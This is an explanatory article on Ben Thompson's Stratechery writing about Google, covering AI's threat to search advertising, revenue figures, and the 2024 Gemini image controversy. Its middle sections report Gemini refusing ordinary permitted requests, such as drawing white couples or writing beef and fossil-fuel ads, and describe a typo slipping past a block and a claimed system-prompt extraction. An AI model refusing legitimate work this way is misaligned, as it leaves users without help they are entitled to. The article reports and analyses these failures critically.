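# Ben Thompson's Stratechery on Google and AI: Search, the Gemini Controversy and Google's Culture

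## Why did Ben Thompson think AI threatened Google Search, and has it?

Ben Thompson is an American business analyst who has written Stratechery, a newsletter about the strategy of technology and media companies, since 2013. In October 2016 he began to argue that artificial intelligence could damage Google's main business, even though he considered Google the clear leader in AI. That business is selling ads beside search results, and in 2025 it still brought in more than half of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

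Thompson publishes one free article a week and three further updates for subscribers. He writes in *About* that subscriptions bring in the vast majority of his income and that he holds no individual stocks in companies he writes about. Since 21 October 2026 he has also had an exclusive sponsor, the payments company Stripe. This is a conflict of interest, which Thompson (2026) promised in *Presented by Stripe* to disclose wherever it might matter. His only financial tie to Google is a talk he gave there in November 2015, which he disclosed in Stratechery's *Google's True Moonshot* (December 2023) as his last speaking engagement for a company. He told his hosts at that talk that their enemy was Google itself, which was still neglecting its iPhone apps. He now accepts paid talks, at $400,000 to $1 million each, but not from companies he covers.

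### Disruption and the price of a click

Thompson's case rests on a theory that the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen set out in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). A *sustaining* innovation improves an established product in ways that its main customers already value. Even a radical piece of engineering is sustaining if the company can sell it to the same people in much the same way. A *disruptive* innovation starts out worse than the established product, but it is usually cheaper, simpler or more convenient. At first only a few customers on the fringe want it, but as it improves, the main customers start to want it too. The dilemma is that a successful company's current product is better and more profitable than the newcomer's, so sensible managers keep investing in it, often until it is too late to change course.

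The same technology can be sustaining for one company and disruptive for another, depending on their business models. Thompson's example in Stratechery's *AI and the Big Five* (January 2023) is Microsoft, which struggled with smartphones but adapted easily to renting out software online, because it already sold software by subscription. He also noted that large companies can win from a disruption, as Apple and Google did when they took over the phone market.

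Google's business model is an auction. Advertisers bid to appear beside the results of a search such as "car insurance". Google shows several ads, and an advertiser pays only when somebody clicks on its ad. In older forms of advertising, advertisers paid for an ad to be shown, and nobody could say with much confidence what that was worth. With Google's system, the people advertisers want to reach decide which ad is good enough by clicking on it. Thompson adds, in a footnote to his 2016 article, that bids run high because a person who clicks may stay a customer for years. A commission on a single purchase, the obvious way for an AI assistant to earn money, would bring in less.

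Search revenue is therefore the number of searches, times the ad clicks per search, times the average price of a click. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people search for car insurance and Google shows each of them a results page with ads. If 100 of them click on an ad and the average price is $20, Google earns $2,000. If Google instead gives each of them one direct answer and no ads, the same 1,000 searches earn nothing, even if the users like the answer better. Google could also put an ad underneath the answer. If 40 people click on it at $20, Google earns $800, and it would need either 2,500 searches or a price of $50 a click to get back to $2,000.

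### From a button to a universal assistant

Thompson first described this problem in Stratechery's *Google and the Limits of Strategy* (October 2016), the day after Google presented its Pixel phone and the Google Assistant, which people could talk to. He started with "I'm Feeling Lucky", an old button on Google's home page that skipped the list of results and took the user straight to the top one. The button suited Google as a technology company because it showed how confident co-founder Larry Page was that the search engine could find the right page. But it made no sense for Google's business, since a user who doesn't choose among results never gets the chance to choose an ad. Thompson asked where the ads would go in an assistant, which has to behave like that button all the time because a person who asks a question aloud wants the right answer, not a list.

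Thompson also saw a problem of reach, because hundreds of millions of iPhone owners would have to download a separate app to get Google's Assistant. He took the Pixel, a $649 phone that was then the only one with the Assistant, as a sign that Google understood these problems and meant to earn money from hardware. He was proved wrong within months, when Google offered the Assistant to other Android phone makers. He admitted this in 2023 but stood by his reasoning about the ads. Even in 2016, he thought a company's culture was harder to change than its business model.

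Thompson made the argument in its most absolute form in 2016, when he wrote that in a world of assistants "there is no room for ads". That is plausible for spoken answers but much less so for text on a screen, where an ad can sit above, below or inside the answer.

In January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released a rival product, the chatbot ChatGPT, Thompson compared Google with Kodak in *AI and the Big Five*. Kodak invented the digital camera, but it also dominated photographic film and made its money there, at very good margins. Because digital cameras need no film, its managers had every incentive to believe they would remain a toy for amateurs until they became cheap in the distant future. Digital cameras did take more than 25 years from their invention to outsell film cameras, and Kodak paid out billions of dollars in dividends in the meantime. Its share price peaked at $94.25 in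 1997, the year Christensen's book came out, and it went bankrupt in 2012.

Google's position looked similar. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Google was rumoured to have a far better chatbot than OpenAI's and claimed to have the best image generator, but it had released neither. Thompson was not surprised, because Google's search results and ads had always left the final choice to the user. He wrote that Google's main business-model innovation over the previous seven years had been to cram more ads into the results.

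The comparison with Kodak is imperfect because customers who switched to digital cameras stopped buying film, whereas people who switch from a results page to a chatbot can still see ads. How much ad revenue Google could lose depends on how many ads a conversation can carry and how often people click on them, and nobody had good evidence on either in January 2023.

One of Thompson's two concessions in that article was that the searches that earn Google the most, such as those for travel and insurance, may not suit a chat interface. Somebody choosing an insurer may prefer a list. If so, chatbots would mostly take over questions on which no advertiser bids, and Google would lose little. But Thompson thought this should worry Google's managers more, because it is the reason disruptive products are easy to dismiss. Managers can correctly tell themselves that their product is better for the most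 profitable uses, while the new product improves and their own gets more bloated. This argument is faithful to Christensen, but it also treats the best objection to the forecast as support for it, which makes the forecast hard to test.

Thompson also conceded that he was not announcing the peak of Google, because he had done that before and been "hilariously wrong". He was almost certainly thinking of *Peak Google*, a Stratechery article from October 2014 in which AI played no part. In it, he compared Google to IBM and Microsoft, which kept dominating mainframes and PCs while larger markets grew up next to them. Companies worldwide then spent about $50 billion a year on search ads, out of a projected $545 billion on all advertising, and most of the total went to brand advertising. Thompson called Google "quite safe" in search, but he expected brand advertising to move from television to the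 feeds of Facebook and similar sites, where Google had little to offer apart from YouTube.

All of Google took in $16.5 billion in the quarter before *Peak Google* appeared. Search alone now brings in nearly four times that much each quarter. In 2023 Thompson blamed mistakes of this kind mostly on timing, and maintained that the outline of Search's peak was clear even if the profits continued for years. That may be right, as it was for Kodak, but the same defense could be made of any predicted decline that hasn't happened yet.

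The third article, *Google's True Moonshot*, considered how Google might respond to the threat. Google had just announced Gemini, its new family of AI models. "Moonshot" is the company's word for long-shot projects such as self-driving cars, most of which Thompson considered science projects that kept profits away from shareholders. He proposed that the real moonshot was Google's mission of organising the world's information. Google could build an assistant so good that people used it all day without thinking about it, and "I'm Feeling Lucky" would become the normal way of finding things out. It could then make money by selling phones with the assistant built in, along with services for businesses and schools. The technology news site The Information had reported that Google was preparing an assistant named Pixie for Pixel phones only. Thompson doubted the "only", because he had believed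 the same idea in 2016 and been wrong, but he liked the logic. He also thought Google was better equipped than anyone else to build such an assistant, given its data, infrastructure and own AI chips.

This would put Google's search revenue at risk, antagonise the other phone makers that use Android, and require huge spending on shops, subsidies and factories. The cautious course was to add AI to existing products and sell it to businesses through Google Cloud. Thompson granted that this could work for a long time, because Search is well protected from competitors by its usefulness, its place as the default on most devices, and users' habits. But he doubted that it would still look wise in ten or twenty years. He agreed with the investor Daniel Gross that the outcome probably depended on three or four people at Google and their appetite for risk.

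### Search revenue and clicks since 2022

Google has mostly taken the cautious course in search, though it has gone further along it than Thompson's Kodak comparison would suggest. It began with AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary results. It then added AI Mode, which lets users talk with a chatbot inside Google Search. The table gives revenue for Alphabet's "Google Search & other" line, which also includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store.

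| Period | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $162.5 billion | – |
| 2023 | $175.0 billion | 8% |
| 2024 | $198.1 billion | 13% |
| 2025 | $224.5 billion | 13% |
| April–June 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% |
| July–September 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Alphabet's annual report for 2025, and those for 2022 and 2023 come from its earlier annual reports. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 comes from PPC Land, a trade site on search advertising, and the third-quarter figure comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

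In the first three years after ChatGPT, Google's search revenue grew by 38%. In 2025 the number of paid clicks rose by 6% and the average price of a click by 7%, which together account for that year's 13% growth in search revenue. Google was therefore not just charging more for fewer sales, as a declining business can do for some time to keep its revenue up. The operating margin of Google Services, the division that contains search and YouTube, rose from just under 40% in 2024 to just over 40% in 2025. That margin leaves out Alphabet's shared AI research, which is reported on a separate line, where the loss grew from $10.5 billion to $16.8 billion.

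AI summaries seem to have reduced clicks on ordinary search results. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. When one appeared, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, against 15% when none did, and they clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1%. The summaries may not be responsible for the whole gap, because this was not an experiment and Google tends to show them for longer searches and for questions, which might lead to fewer clicks anyway. Pew also counted only clicks on ordinary results, which earn Google nothing. Google's paid clicks went up that year, so the likely losers are the websites that used to get the visits.

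Up to the end of 2025, the ads stayed about where they had been, on the page around the AI summary. In June 2025, Thompson accepted in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* that AI Overviews had so far kept up the rate at which searches earn money, though he still classed chatbots as disruptive to Search.

AI Mode is a harder test because the conversation replaces the results page. It is much closer to the assistant Thompson had in mind in 2016. In September, Battelle (2026) wrote in *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* that Google had built AI Mode into its main search service less than four months earlier, and that more than a billion people had adopted it almost immediately. The article also cites Google's own estimate that the number of queries was doubling every quarter.

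Then growth in search revenue slowed. Revenue had risen by 17% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, and by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Forrester (2026) in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*. It rose by 17% in the second quarter, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, but by only 12% in the third. Revenue barely rose between the second and third quarters, whereas the growth rates imply that it rose by 4% or 5% between the same two quarters of 2025. Google said that lower earnings from AI Mode were one reason for the slowdown, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. Alphabet's shares fell by about 12.6% the next day, which reduced its market value by nearly $500 billion, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Alphabet shares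 fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*. The same results contained other news, such as a 24% drop in net income that came largely from losses on Alphabet's shareholdings, so the fall in the share price is a poor measure of what investors think about search.

In the same quarter, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that search queries were growing faster than at any time in five years. The $800 version of the insurance example would produce this pattern of more searches and slower revenue growth, because people ask more questions and each one earns less. If queries grew by more than 12%, revenue per query fell. That is less alarming than it sounds, because conversations generate follow-up questions, and someone who asks an AI three things about an insurance policy is still buying one policy. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's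 filing that paid clicks were still rising, by 8% for the quarter compared with 11% for the first nine months of the year, while the average price of a click rose by 4%.

### What would refute the forecast

This growth is consistent with a theory of slow disruption. Kodak made good money for decades after it invented the digital camera, which fits Christensen's theory that a new product first attracts the customers who matter least to the incumbent. For Google, those would be people asking questions on which no advertiser bids, and its revenue would hardly change if they all switched to ChatGPT. A single weak quarter doesn't confirm the theory either. Google gave other reasons for the slowdown besides AI Mode, and Alphabet says in its annual report that it generally works on the user experience of new products before trying to make money from them, so AI Mode should earn less at first whether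 or not Thompson is right.

Evidence would count against Thompson if AI Mode handled a large share of the searches that make money, such as those for insurance and travel, and earned as much from each as the old results page did, for several years and at similar margins. Conversational search would then have proved to be a sustaining innovation for Google. Thompson would look right if paid clicks began to fall while queries kept rising, or if AI Mode still earned less per purchase after Google had spent years working on its ads. He would also look right if people took their commercial searches to a competitor. That loss might show up late in Google's revenue, because the remaining advertisers, bidding for a smaller audience, can push up the price of each click for a while.

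One part of the Kodak comparison already looks wrong. In the innovator's dilemma, managers hold back a new product to protect the old one, and Google seemed to be doing that in January 2023. But by the autumn of 2026 it had put a chatbot in front of more than a billion users of its most profitable product, knowing that the chatbot earned less. The AI Mode results are the first real support for Thompson's economic argument that an answer earns less than a page of choices. Use of AI Mode is doubling every quarter, so it should take less time than the 25 years in the Kodak comparison to find out whether the gap lasts.

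## What did Gemini get wrong in February 2024, and what did Thompson conclude?

Until February 2024, Thompson's case against Google was mainly about how it made money. That month, Gemini generated historically inaccurate images and then gave several strange answers about politics. Within days, Thompson was arguing that Google's culture was a bigger obstacle than its business model.

### From launch to pause in three weeks

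Google's chatbot was still called Bard when it began generating images on 1 February 2024, free in most countries, according to Android Authority's *Google Bard's latest update turns your words into AI images* (2024). Google renamed it Gemini later that month. A separate model, Imagen 2, generated the images.

Complaints about Gemini's images spread on the social network X in the week of 19 February. A former Google employee posted the results of requests such as "generate a picture of a Swedish woman", in which nearly everyone was a person of colour. Other users, many of them on the political right, then asked for historical figures and posted pictures of Black Founding Fathers and of German soldiers from 1943 who looked Black or Asian. On 21 February Google said that Gemini was "missing the mark" with such pictures, and on 22 February it stopped the chatbot from generating images of people.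 The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, apologised and blamed faulty tuning in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

Some press reports confused two versions of Gemini. Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, dated the faulty version to 15 February, the day Google announced Gemini 1.5, a model that can take in book-length documents. The newsletter The Batch made the same mistake in *Google's Troubled Gemini Launch, OpenAI's Next Act, Groq's Blazing Inference Speed*, then published a correction saying that the pictures came from the older Gemini 1.0 working with Imagen 2. Thompson was therefore not contradicting himself when he praised Gemini 1.5 and attacked the pictures in the same articles.

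### Which pictures did reporters reproduce?

Much of what people remember of the episode circulated only as screenshots, but reporters at The Verge got some historically inaccurate pictures themselves. In *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson writes that on 21 February a colleague asked Gemini's mobile app for a German soldier from 1943 and got what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s and got pictures that Gemini described as "diverse", including apparently Black and Native American women. No woman served in the Senate until 1922, and the first to do so was white.

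Another set of soldier pictures came from a user who exchanged messages with The New York Times but would not give a full name. Gemini first refused the request, then complied when the user misspelled "soldier" as "Solidier", according to the Bangkok Post's *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*, a reprint of the Times report. So Google had some kind of block on such requests that a typo could bypass.

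The Founding Fathers are a weaker case, because Gemini did not always get them wrong. When Robertson asked for them, it returned groups of almost entirely white men in wigs. The viral pictures could still be real, since an image generator gives different results each time and Google was already working on a fix.

Users also complained that Gemini refused to draw white people. Screenshots showed it drawing Chinese and Black couples but declining to draw white ones, on the ground that it had to avoid "harmful stereotypes and biases". Thompson made the same complaint on X: "You straight up refuse to depict white people." The Associated Press reported in Quartz that its reporters could not check this because Gemini was refusing every request for people by the time they tried. The refusal can't have been total, because Robertson's request for "an American woman" produced two women who looked white.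 But Google came close to confirming the complaint when Raghavan wrote that the model had become far too cautious, and that the company had not wanted it to refuse pictures of any particular group.

### The text answers and the share price

Once Gemini no longer produced pictures of people, critics turned to its text. On Sunday 25 February, the statistician Nate Silver repeated another user's question about whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini answered that it was "not possible to say", according to BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*. When asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, Gemini answered "never". Jenner replied that she would be fine with it, according to Kleinman's *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem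 won't be an easy fix*.

Two writers tested answers of this kind on 27 February, with mixed results. In *The Gemini Incident Continues*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Gemini still refused to recommend eating more meat. Business Insider's *Google has a new 'woke' AI problem with Gemini* (2024) reports that Gemini wrote an advertising campaign for beef but added a reminder about ethical concerns. Gemini would not write a campaign for fossil fuels. It now answered the question about Hitler and Musk sensibly, which suggests that Google was patching the most embarrassing cases as they became famous. Mowshowitz also got a birthday toast to Jeff Bezos, which Gemini had reportedly refused to write for somebody else. He noted that the same request could fail once and succeed the next time, so a single screenshot is weak evidence of how often Gemini behaved that way.

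Alphabet's shares fell by up to 4.4% on Monday 26 February, cutting the company's value by more than $70 billion, according to Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal*. A few days after the pause, the loss had reached 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, while the S&P 500 had lost only 0.3%, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. The wider market therefore doesn't explain the fall, though other worries about Google may have contributed. Mowshowitz thought people were making too much of the fall. By his reckoning, the shares were down only 1.5% over five days on that Monday, which was small compared with their range over the past year.

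Pichai told staff on 27 February that the answers were "completely unacceptable". Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Alphabet for all its documents on how it moderated Gemini's output, according to the magazine Reason. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had said on 26 February that repairing the image generator would take weeks, but it took six months. Axios reported on 28 August that Gemini was generating images of people again, in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Paying users got the feature first, in English only, and it excludes minors and photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, according to Google's *New in Gemini*.

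### Thompson's first explanation: fear

Thompson wrote about the pictures on 21 February, before the pause, in a subscriber update called *Groq Costs, Gemini Pro 1.5, Google's Timidity*. He blamed over-aggressive reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a company trains a model's behaviour on people's ratings of its answers. Technology companies had long been sensitive to accusations of bias, and he could understand why Google would want variety in pictures of imaginary scenes. But many of these pictures were about actual history, and he quoted George Orwell's *1984* on a state that repaints every picture and rewrites every book.

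Thompson thought the most generous explanation was that Google was scared of criticism. He considered this just as bad as a political motive, because Google was sacrificing its mission of organising the world's information to avoid some bad press. He also connected this fear to his older argument about search. Google had the models and the infrastructure, but AI threatened its business model, so it would need to be bold to win. He saw "abject timidity" in the pictures.

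### His second explanation: culture

Five days later, in *Gemini and Google's Culture* (26 February 2024), Thompson decided that timidity did not fully explain Gemini's behavior. He cited reports that its text answers had refused to promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or help sell a goldfish. Gemini had also reportedly called effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, a violent ideology, and put libertarians on the same moral level as Stalin. Thompson thought the answers shared one viewpoint, and he borrowed Silver's description of it as the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's left-leaning legislature. He reasoned that a company that was merely afraid of criticism would not let its chatbot express such opinions openly.

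This is the weakest step in the argument. Declining to choose between Hitler and Musk is evasive, as one would expect from a timid company. Cases where Gemini helped one side but not the other are better evidence. *The Gemini Incident Continues* gives several examples. Gemini would argue that rights come from a social contract but not that they are natural, and it would advise on earning money from the cryptocurrency Ethereum but not on mining Bitcoin. Even a lopsided pattern could come from fear, though, if Google was more afraid of critics on the left than on the right. The examples are also a skewed sample, because people were hunting for embarrassing answers and had no reason to post the balanced ones.

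To explain how a large company could release such a product, Thompson turned to the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. Schein's *Organizational Culture and Leadership* argues that a culture rests on assumptions that members of an organisation no longer debate or even notice. Questioning these assumptions causes anxiety, so people prefer to see events as confirming them, and will distort or deny what is happening if they have to. Thompson adds that the assumptions that let a company grow very large later prevent it from changing direction and from seeing that it needs to.

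His example was Microsoft, which began with the goal of a computer on every desk and in every home, running Microsoft software. After two decades of dominance, the company had come to assume that all computers would naturally run its software. Thompson wrote that it would have been more shocking if Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, had *not* laughed at the iPhone in 2007. Microsoft started work on a proper competitor a year and a half later, but it assumed it had time to start with a worse product and win through superior resources, as it had against rival web browsers. It also assumed that its hold on Windows and Office would carry over to phones. In September 2010, its employees celebrated finishing Windows Phone 7 by parading through the company's campus with mock hearses for the iPhone and the BlackBerry. By then, Thompson wrote, nearly everyone outside Microsoft could see that its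 phone efforts were doomed.

Google's equivalent, in Thompson's account, grew out of its unofficial motto, "Don't be evil". When Google went public in 2004, Larry Page explained the motto to investors by promising unbiased search results that nobody could pay to influence. Thompson thought Google had largely kept that promise, but he wondered whether some employees had come to find neutrality too limiting. He pointed to a leaked video of a staff meeting after the 2016 election, in which executives expressed dismay at Donald Trump's victory. Google replied at the time that no political bias had ever influenced its products. Thompson then quoted the activist Angela Davis's line that in a racist society it is not enough to be non-racist and "we must be anti-racist", and suggested that some at Google felt a similar duty to be "anti-evil".

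A monopoly gets little warning when its assumptions are wrong because its customers can't easily leave. Windows had protected Microsoft for so long that its staff could believe they had beaten the iPhone. Thompson argued that search had likewise protected Google for so long that the company could believe it had "not just the right but the obligation" to tell users what to think.

Thompson's comparison has stronger evidence for Microsoft than for Google. Microsoft's employees held their funeral in public, and the company's failure in phones is well documented. For Google, he inferred the beliefs of Gemini's makers from the product's behaviour and one meeting more than seven years earlier. His wording here is tentative ("one does wonder", "perhaps"), but his conclusions are much firmer. Google also had no monopoly in chatbots, and it withdrew the pictures of people within days of the first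 complaints, whereas Microsoft took years to accept that it had lost.

### What Thompson wanted changed

Thompson also used Microsoft as his example of how to repair a culture. He cited Schein's view that destroying a culture that no longer works can be the ultimate act of leadership. In Thompson's view, Ballmer's successor, Satya Nadella, did this in 2014 when he announced Office for the iPad at his first public event as chief executive. Nadella thereby showed employees that the company's software no longer existed to protect Windows. Thompson wrote at the time that a chief executive can't do all the work or reverse an industry's direction, but can choose whether to accept reality.

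Two of Thompson's four remedies in *Gemini and Google's Culture* were for people outside Google. He wanted governments to allow open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, to flourish. He thought Google and OpenAI were entitled to give their models any viewpoint they liked, but people should have alternatives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar case, comparing a diversity of AI assistants to a free press. Thompson also wanted people in technology who disliked telling others what to think to say so publicly. He believed most had kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs or being shouted at online, which let the loudest people dominate the debate.

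The other two were for Google itself. Thompson wrote that it should remove employees who were attracted by its power and wanted to use it to "execute their political program", and return decisions to "those who actually want to make a good product". It should also remove the people who had let those employees run amok, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai". The nicest thing one could say about Google's managers, he wrote, was that they just wanted to build products and not get yelled at, which he did not count as leadership. He therefore blamed both a group of employees with a political programme and a management too timid to stop them.

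Thompson still thought Google "should dominate AI" because of its research and infrastructure, and he wrote in the same article that it was in nowhere near as bad a state as Microsoft at the time of the funeral. He gave so much weight to Google's culture because the company had so many advantages.

### One answer for everybody

A week later, in Stratechery's *Aggregator's AI Risk* (4 March 2024), Thompson looked at the economics of the problem. He was responding to news that Meta's image generator, Imagine, had been making the same mistakes as Gemini. It showed Black popes when asked for a group of popes, and only women when asked for professional American football players. Thompson accepted that this was a useful answer to anyone who thought only Google had built a particular view of the world into its model. That weakens the case for blaming Google's own culture, though it fits a broader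 complaint about Silicon Valley.

*Aggregator* is Thompson's term for a company, such as Google or Meta, that gains power over its suppliers by attracting a very large number of users directly. Anyone can publish on the internet at almost no cost, so readers need help finding things. They start at Google, and websites have to accept Google's terms to reach them. Google's costs are enormous ($223 billion in 2023, by Thompson's count), but they pay off because Google spreads them over most of the world.

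That makes it expensive to offend people. Suppose a search engine costs $80 million a year to run and earns $1 from each of its 100 million users, for a profit of $20 million. If a tenth of the users take offense and leave, revenue falls to $90 million while costs hardly change, so the profit halves.

Search rarely forced Google to take that risk. Its employees might have been distraught about Trump's election, but people who searched for pro-Trump articles still found them. Thompson now saw that this abundance of results had protected Google politically. A chatbot removes that protection because it gives only one answer, and "it is impossible for that single answer to make everyone happy". If Google had pushed Gemini the other way, it would have offended a different set of people, including some of those now complaining. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly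 told Kleinman that there was no easy fix because there was "no single answer to what the outputs should be". Thompson expected AI to raise Google's computing and data costs while giving dissatisfied users a reason to leave, and he wrote that losing users is the only thing that can bring an Aggregator down.

Thompson proposed giving different users different answers. A chatbot adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to whatever the user types. Thompson quoted a passage that someone on X claimed to have extracted from Gemini. He had not checked it himself but thought it matched the pictures. The passage told the model to specify different genders and ethnicities "if I forgot to do so", as though the user had written it. If the passage is genuine, the added sentences at least partly caused the false pictures, and the RLHF that Thompson had blamed on 21 February was not the whole cause.

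He suggested that Google write and publish many such prompts, then choose one for each user based on their interests, location and preferences. Google was already developing a similar system for advertising, called Topics, in which the browser keeps a list of its user's interests. With these prompts, the chatbot would give people what they want, which is how Aggregators became powerful. Thompson admitted that people with "wrong" beliefs would get more of what they already believed, perhaps more efficiently than from today's social media feeds. He accepted that as part of the human condition, and repeated that Google had to part with employees who saw the company as a political project.

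Personalised prompts could help with questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as whether to eat meat. But they would not fix the error that started the controversy, because a picture of a German soldier in 1943 should look much the same whoever asks for it.

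## Was Google's culture to blame?

Google's own explanation was technical rather than political. Raghavan blamed two faults in Gemini's tuning, the adjustments a company makes to a model's behaviour after its main training. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range is plainly wrong, and the model was too cautious, which led to its refusals. If that explanation is complete, Google needed better testing, and Thompson's call to remove employees and possibly the chief executive was an overreaction.

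### How an instruction to vary people produced false history

Google was trying to solve a real problem, which is that image models tend to reproduce the imbalances in the pictures they learn from. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 showed white men 97% of the time when users asked for a "CEO" or a "director", according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*. In 2022, OpenAI added a correction for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender. Raghavan gave a similar reason for Google's correction, saying that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

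*Google's Culture of Fear*, Solana's article in Pirate Wires, gives the most detailed description of how Google did this. Pirate Wires is openly hostile to corporate diversity programmes. Solana relied on anonymous employees, so the details are uncertain, but they are consistent with the pictures Gemini produced. When a user asked for an image, Gemini passed the request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite it. Google had trained this smaller model on examples from a third model, which worked from several pages of instructions about diversity. "Show me an auto mechanic" became a set of requests that included an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and a Black woman holding a wrench. An image model then drew the rewritten requests, with safety checks before and after for things like self-harm and pictures of real people.

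A request for a German soldier from 1943 doesn't mention ethnicity either. A rewriting model that has learned to add an ethnicity will do so here, and the image model will draw a Black soldier because the rewritten request specifies one, even if it learned from thousands of accurate photographs of German soldiers. This can happen without anyone at Google holding an opinion about the German army.

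Raghavan did not explain how the excessive caution arose. One common cause is training a model on examples of requests it should refuse, which leads it to refuse similar requests too. If many of those examples were racist requests that mentioned white people, a request for "a white couple" would resemble them more than a request for "a Black couple" would. That could explain why Gemini reportedly refused to draw a white couple but drew a Black couple, though this is a guess about its training.

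### From a model's answers to its makers' motives

In Stratechery, Thompson inferred from Gemini's text answers that people at Google felt obliged to tell users what to believe. That inference is hard to defend because no employee wrote those answers. They came from training text, people's ratings, written guidelines and hidden instructions, which together can produce results that none of the contributors wanted. Block and Reingold (2024) report in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in March 2024 that the company hadn't fully understood why Gemini "leans left in many cases".

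A rule applied without regard to context also explains the most notorious pictures better than political conviction does. It is hard to see how images of Black Nazis would help any left-wing cause, and Solana's sources said that Gemini's own team considered them the real failure because they offended people of colour.

A former researcher at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, told Block and Reingold that the model is "just a reflection of the people who trained it". This is true to the extent that somebody at Google chose which bias to correct and how strongly. But someone who wants fewer all-white pictures of chief executives doesn't necessarily want to tell users what to think about fossil fuels.

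The evidence that Google's workforce leaned left is stronger than the evidence that its employees used Gemini to promote their views. Block and Reingold report that 88% of political donations by Google employees in 2020, almost $5.5 million, went to Democrats. Former employees told the pair that managers discouraged them from hiring white men, and that engineers had to state the "DEI impact" (diversity, equity and inclusion) of even tiny software fixes. Their most prominent source, Shaun Maguire, worked for Google's investment arm and left in 2019, more than four years before Gemini came out. The investment arm called his claims about its hiring "baseless and factually inaccurate".

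### How did it pass review?

A better argument for Thompson's case comes from Nate Silver, whom he quoted. Silver called requests for Vikings or ice hockey players "the base case, not an edge case", so anyone who played with the product for a few minutes should have noticed the problem. He asked how a company worth $1.8 trillion had approved it. A tuning error doesn't explain the approval, because all AI companies make tuning errors and are supposed to catch them before release.

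Google came close to conceding the point. Raghavan wrote before the row over Gemini's text answers, but four days later Pichai addressed them too in a memo to staff, and admitted that some responses had "shown bias". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024) reproduces the memo in full. Brin said that Google had "definitely messed up" the image feature, mostly through a lack of thorough testing, Fortune (2024) reported.

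Haste is an obvious reason for poor testing. Google had declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and had been trying to catch up since. Semafor's reporter thought the episode showed how fast Google was now moving, and that it was an attempt to reduce bias that failed in a way nobody intended. Haste can even explain why the mistakes in the pictures all went in one direction. The correction for bias pushed only one way, so without enough testing it would go wrong only that way. The text answers are harder to explain like this, because they covered subjects as unrelated as meat and cryptocurrency.

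But Solana's sources said that Gemini's team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch, and knew that the rewriting made even harmless results worse. One person close to the system estimated that "probably half of our engineering hours" went into it. If the sources are right, the team released Gemini knowing about the fault, so it also had a problem of judgement or authority that more testing wouldn't fix.

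Several accounts point to a lack of clear authority. Kantrowitz (2024), in *Inside the Crisis at Google*, objected that culture-war explanations gave Google's "organizational coherence a bit too much credit". Solana, who had reason to prefer such an explanation, largely agreed. In his account, thousands of people worked on pieces of Gemini but seldom worked together. The safety team for image and text generation did not build on the policies Google's search team had established over many years, and Gemini's developers lost or ignored offers of help from other teams. Nobody he interviewed could name the person responsible for the failure. He called the politics a symptom of two larger problems, the innovator's dilemma and, "probably more importantly", the fact that nobody was in charge.

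Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google fired her, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Thompson. She argued in Time that Google had too little expertise in AI ethics where it was needed. In her view, developers should list the foreseeable uses of a product, including malicious ones, and work out how it should respond to each. For Gemini, that would have meant distinguishing requests for historical pictures from requests for varied ones. Mitchell thought Google had guarded against showing too many white people, because it had already suffered a famous scandal over racist image labelling and could easily imagine another, but had failed to account for context.

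Mitchell guessed that the people with the right skills had lacked power. Solana's sources partly contradict this, since they said the Responsible AI team was the main champion of the rewriting system. Both could be right if that team had enough influence to get a diversity system built but the people who understood how the public would use it had no say in its design. Mitchell also has a personal stake, because she believes Google fired her over a report that warned of such problems.

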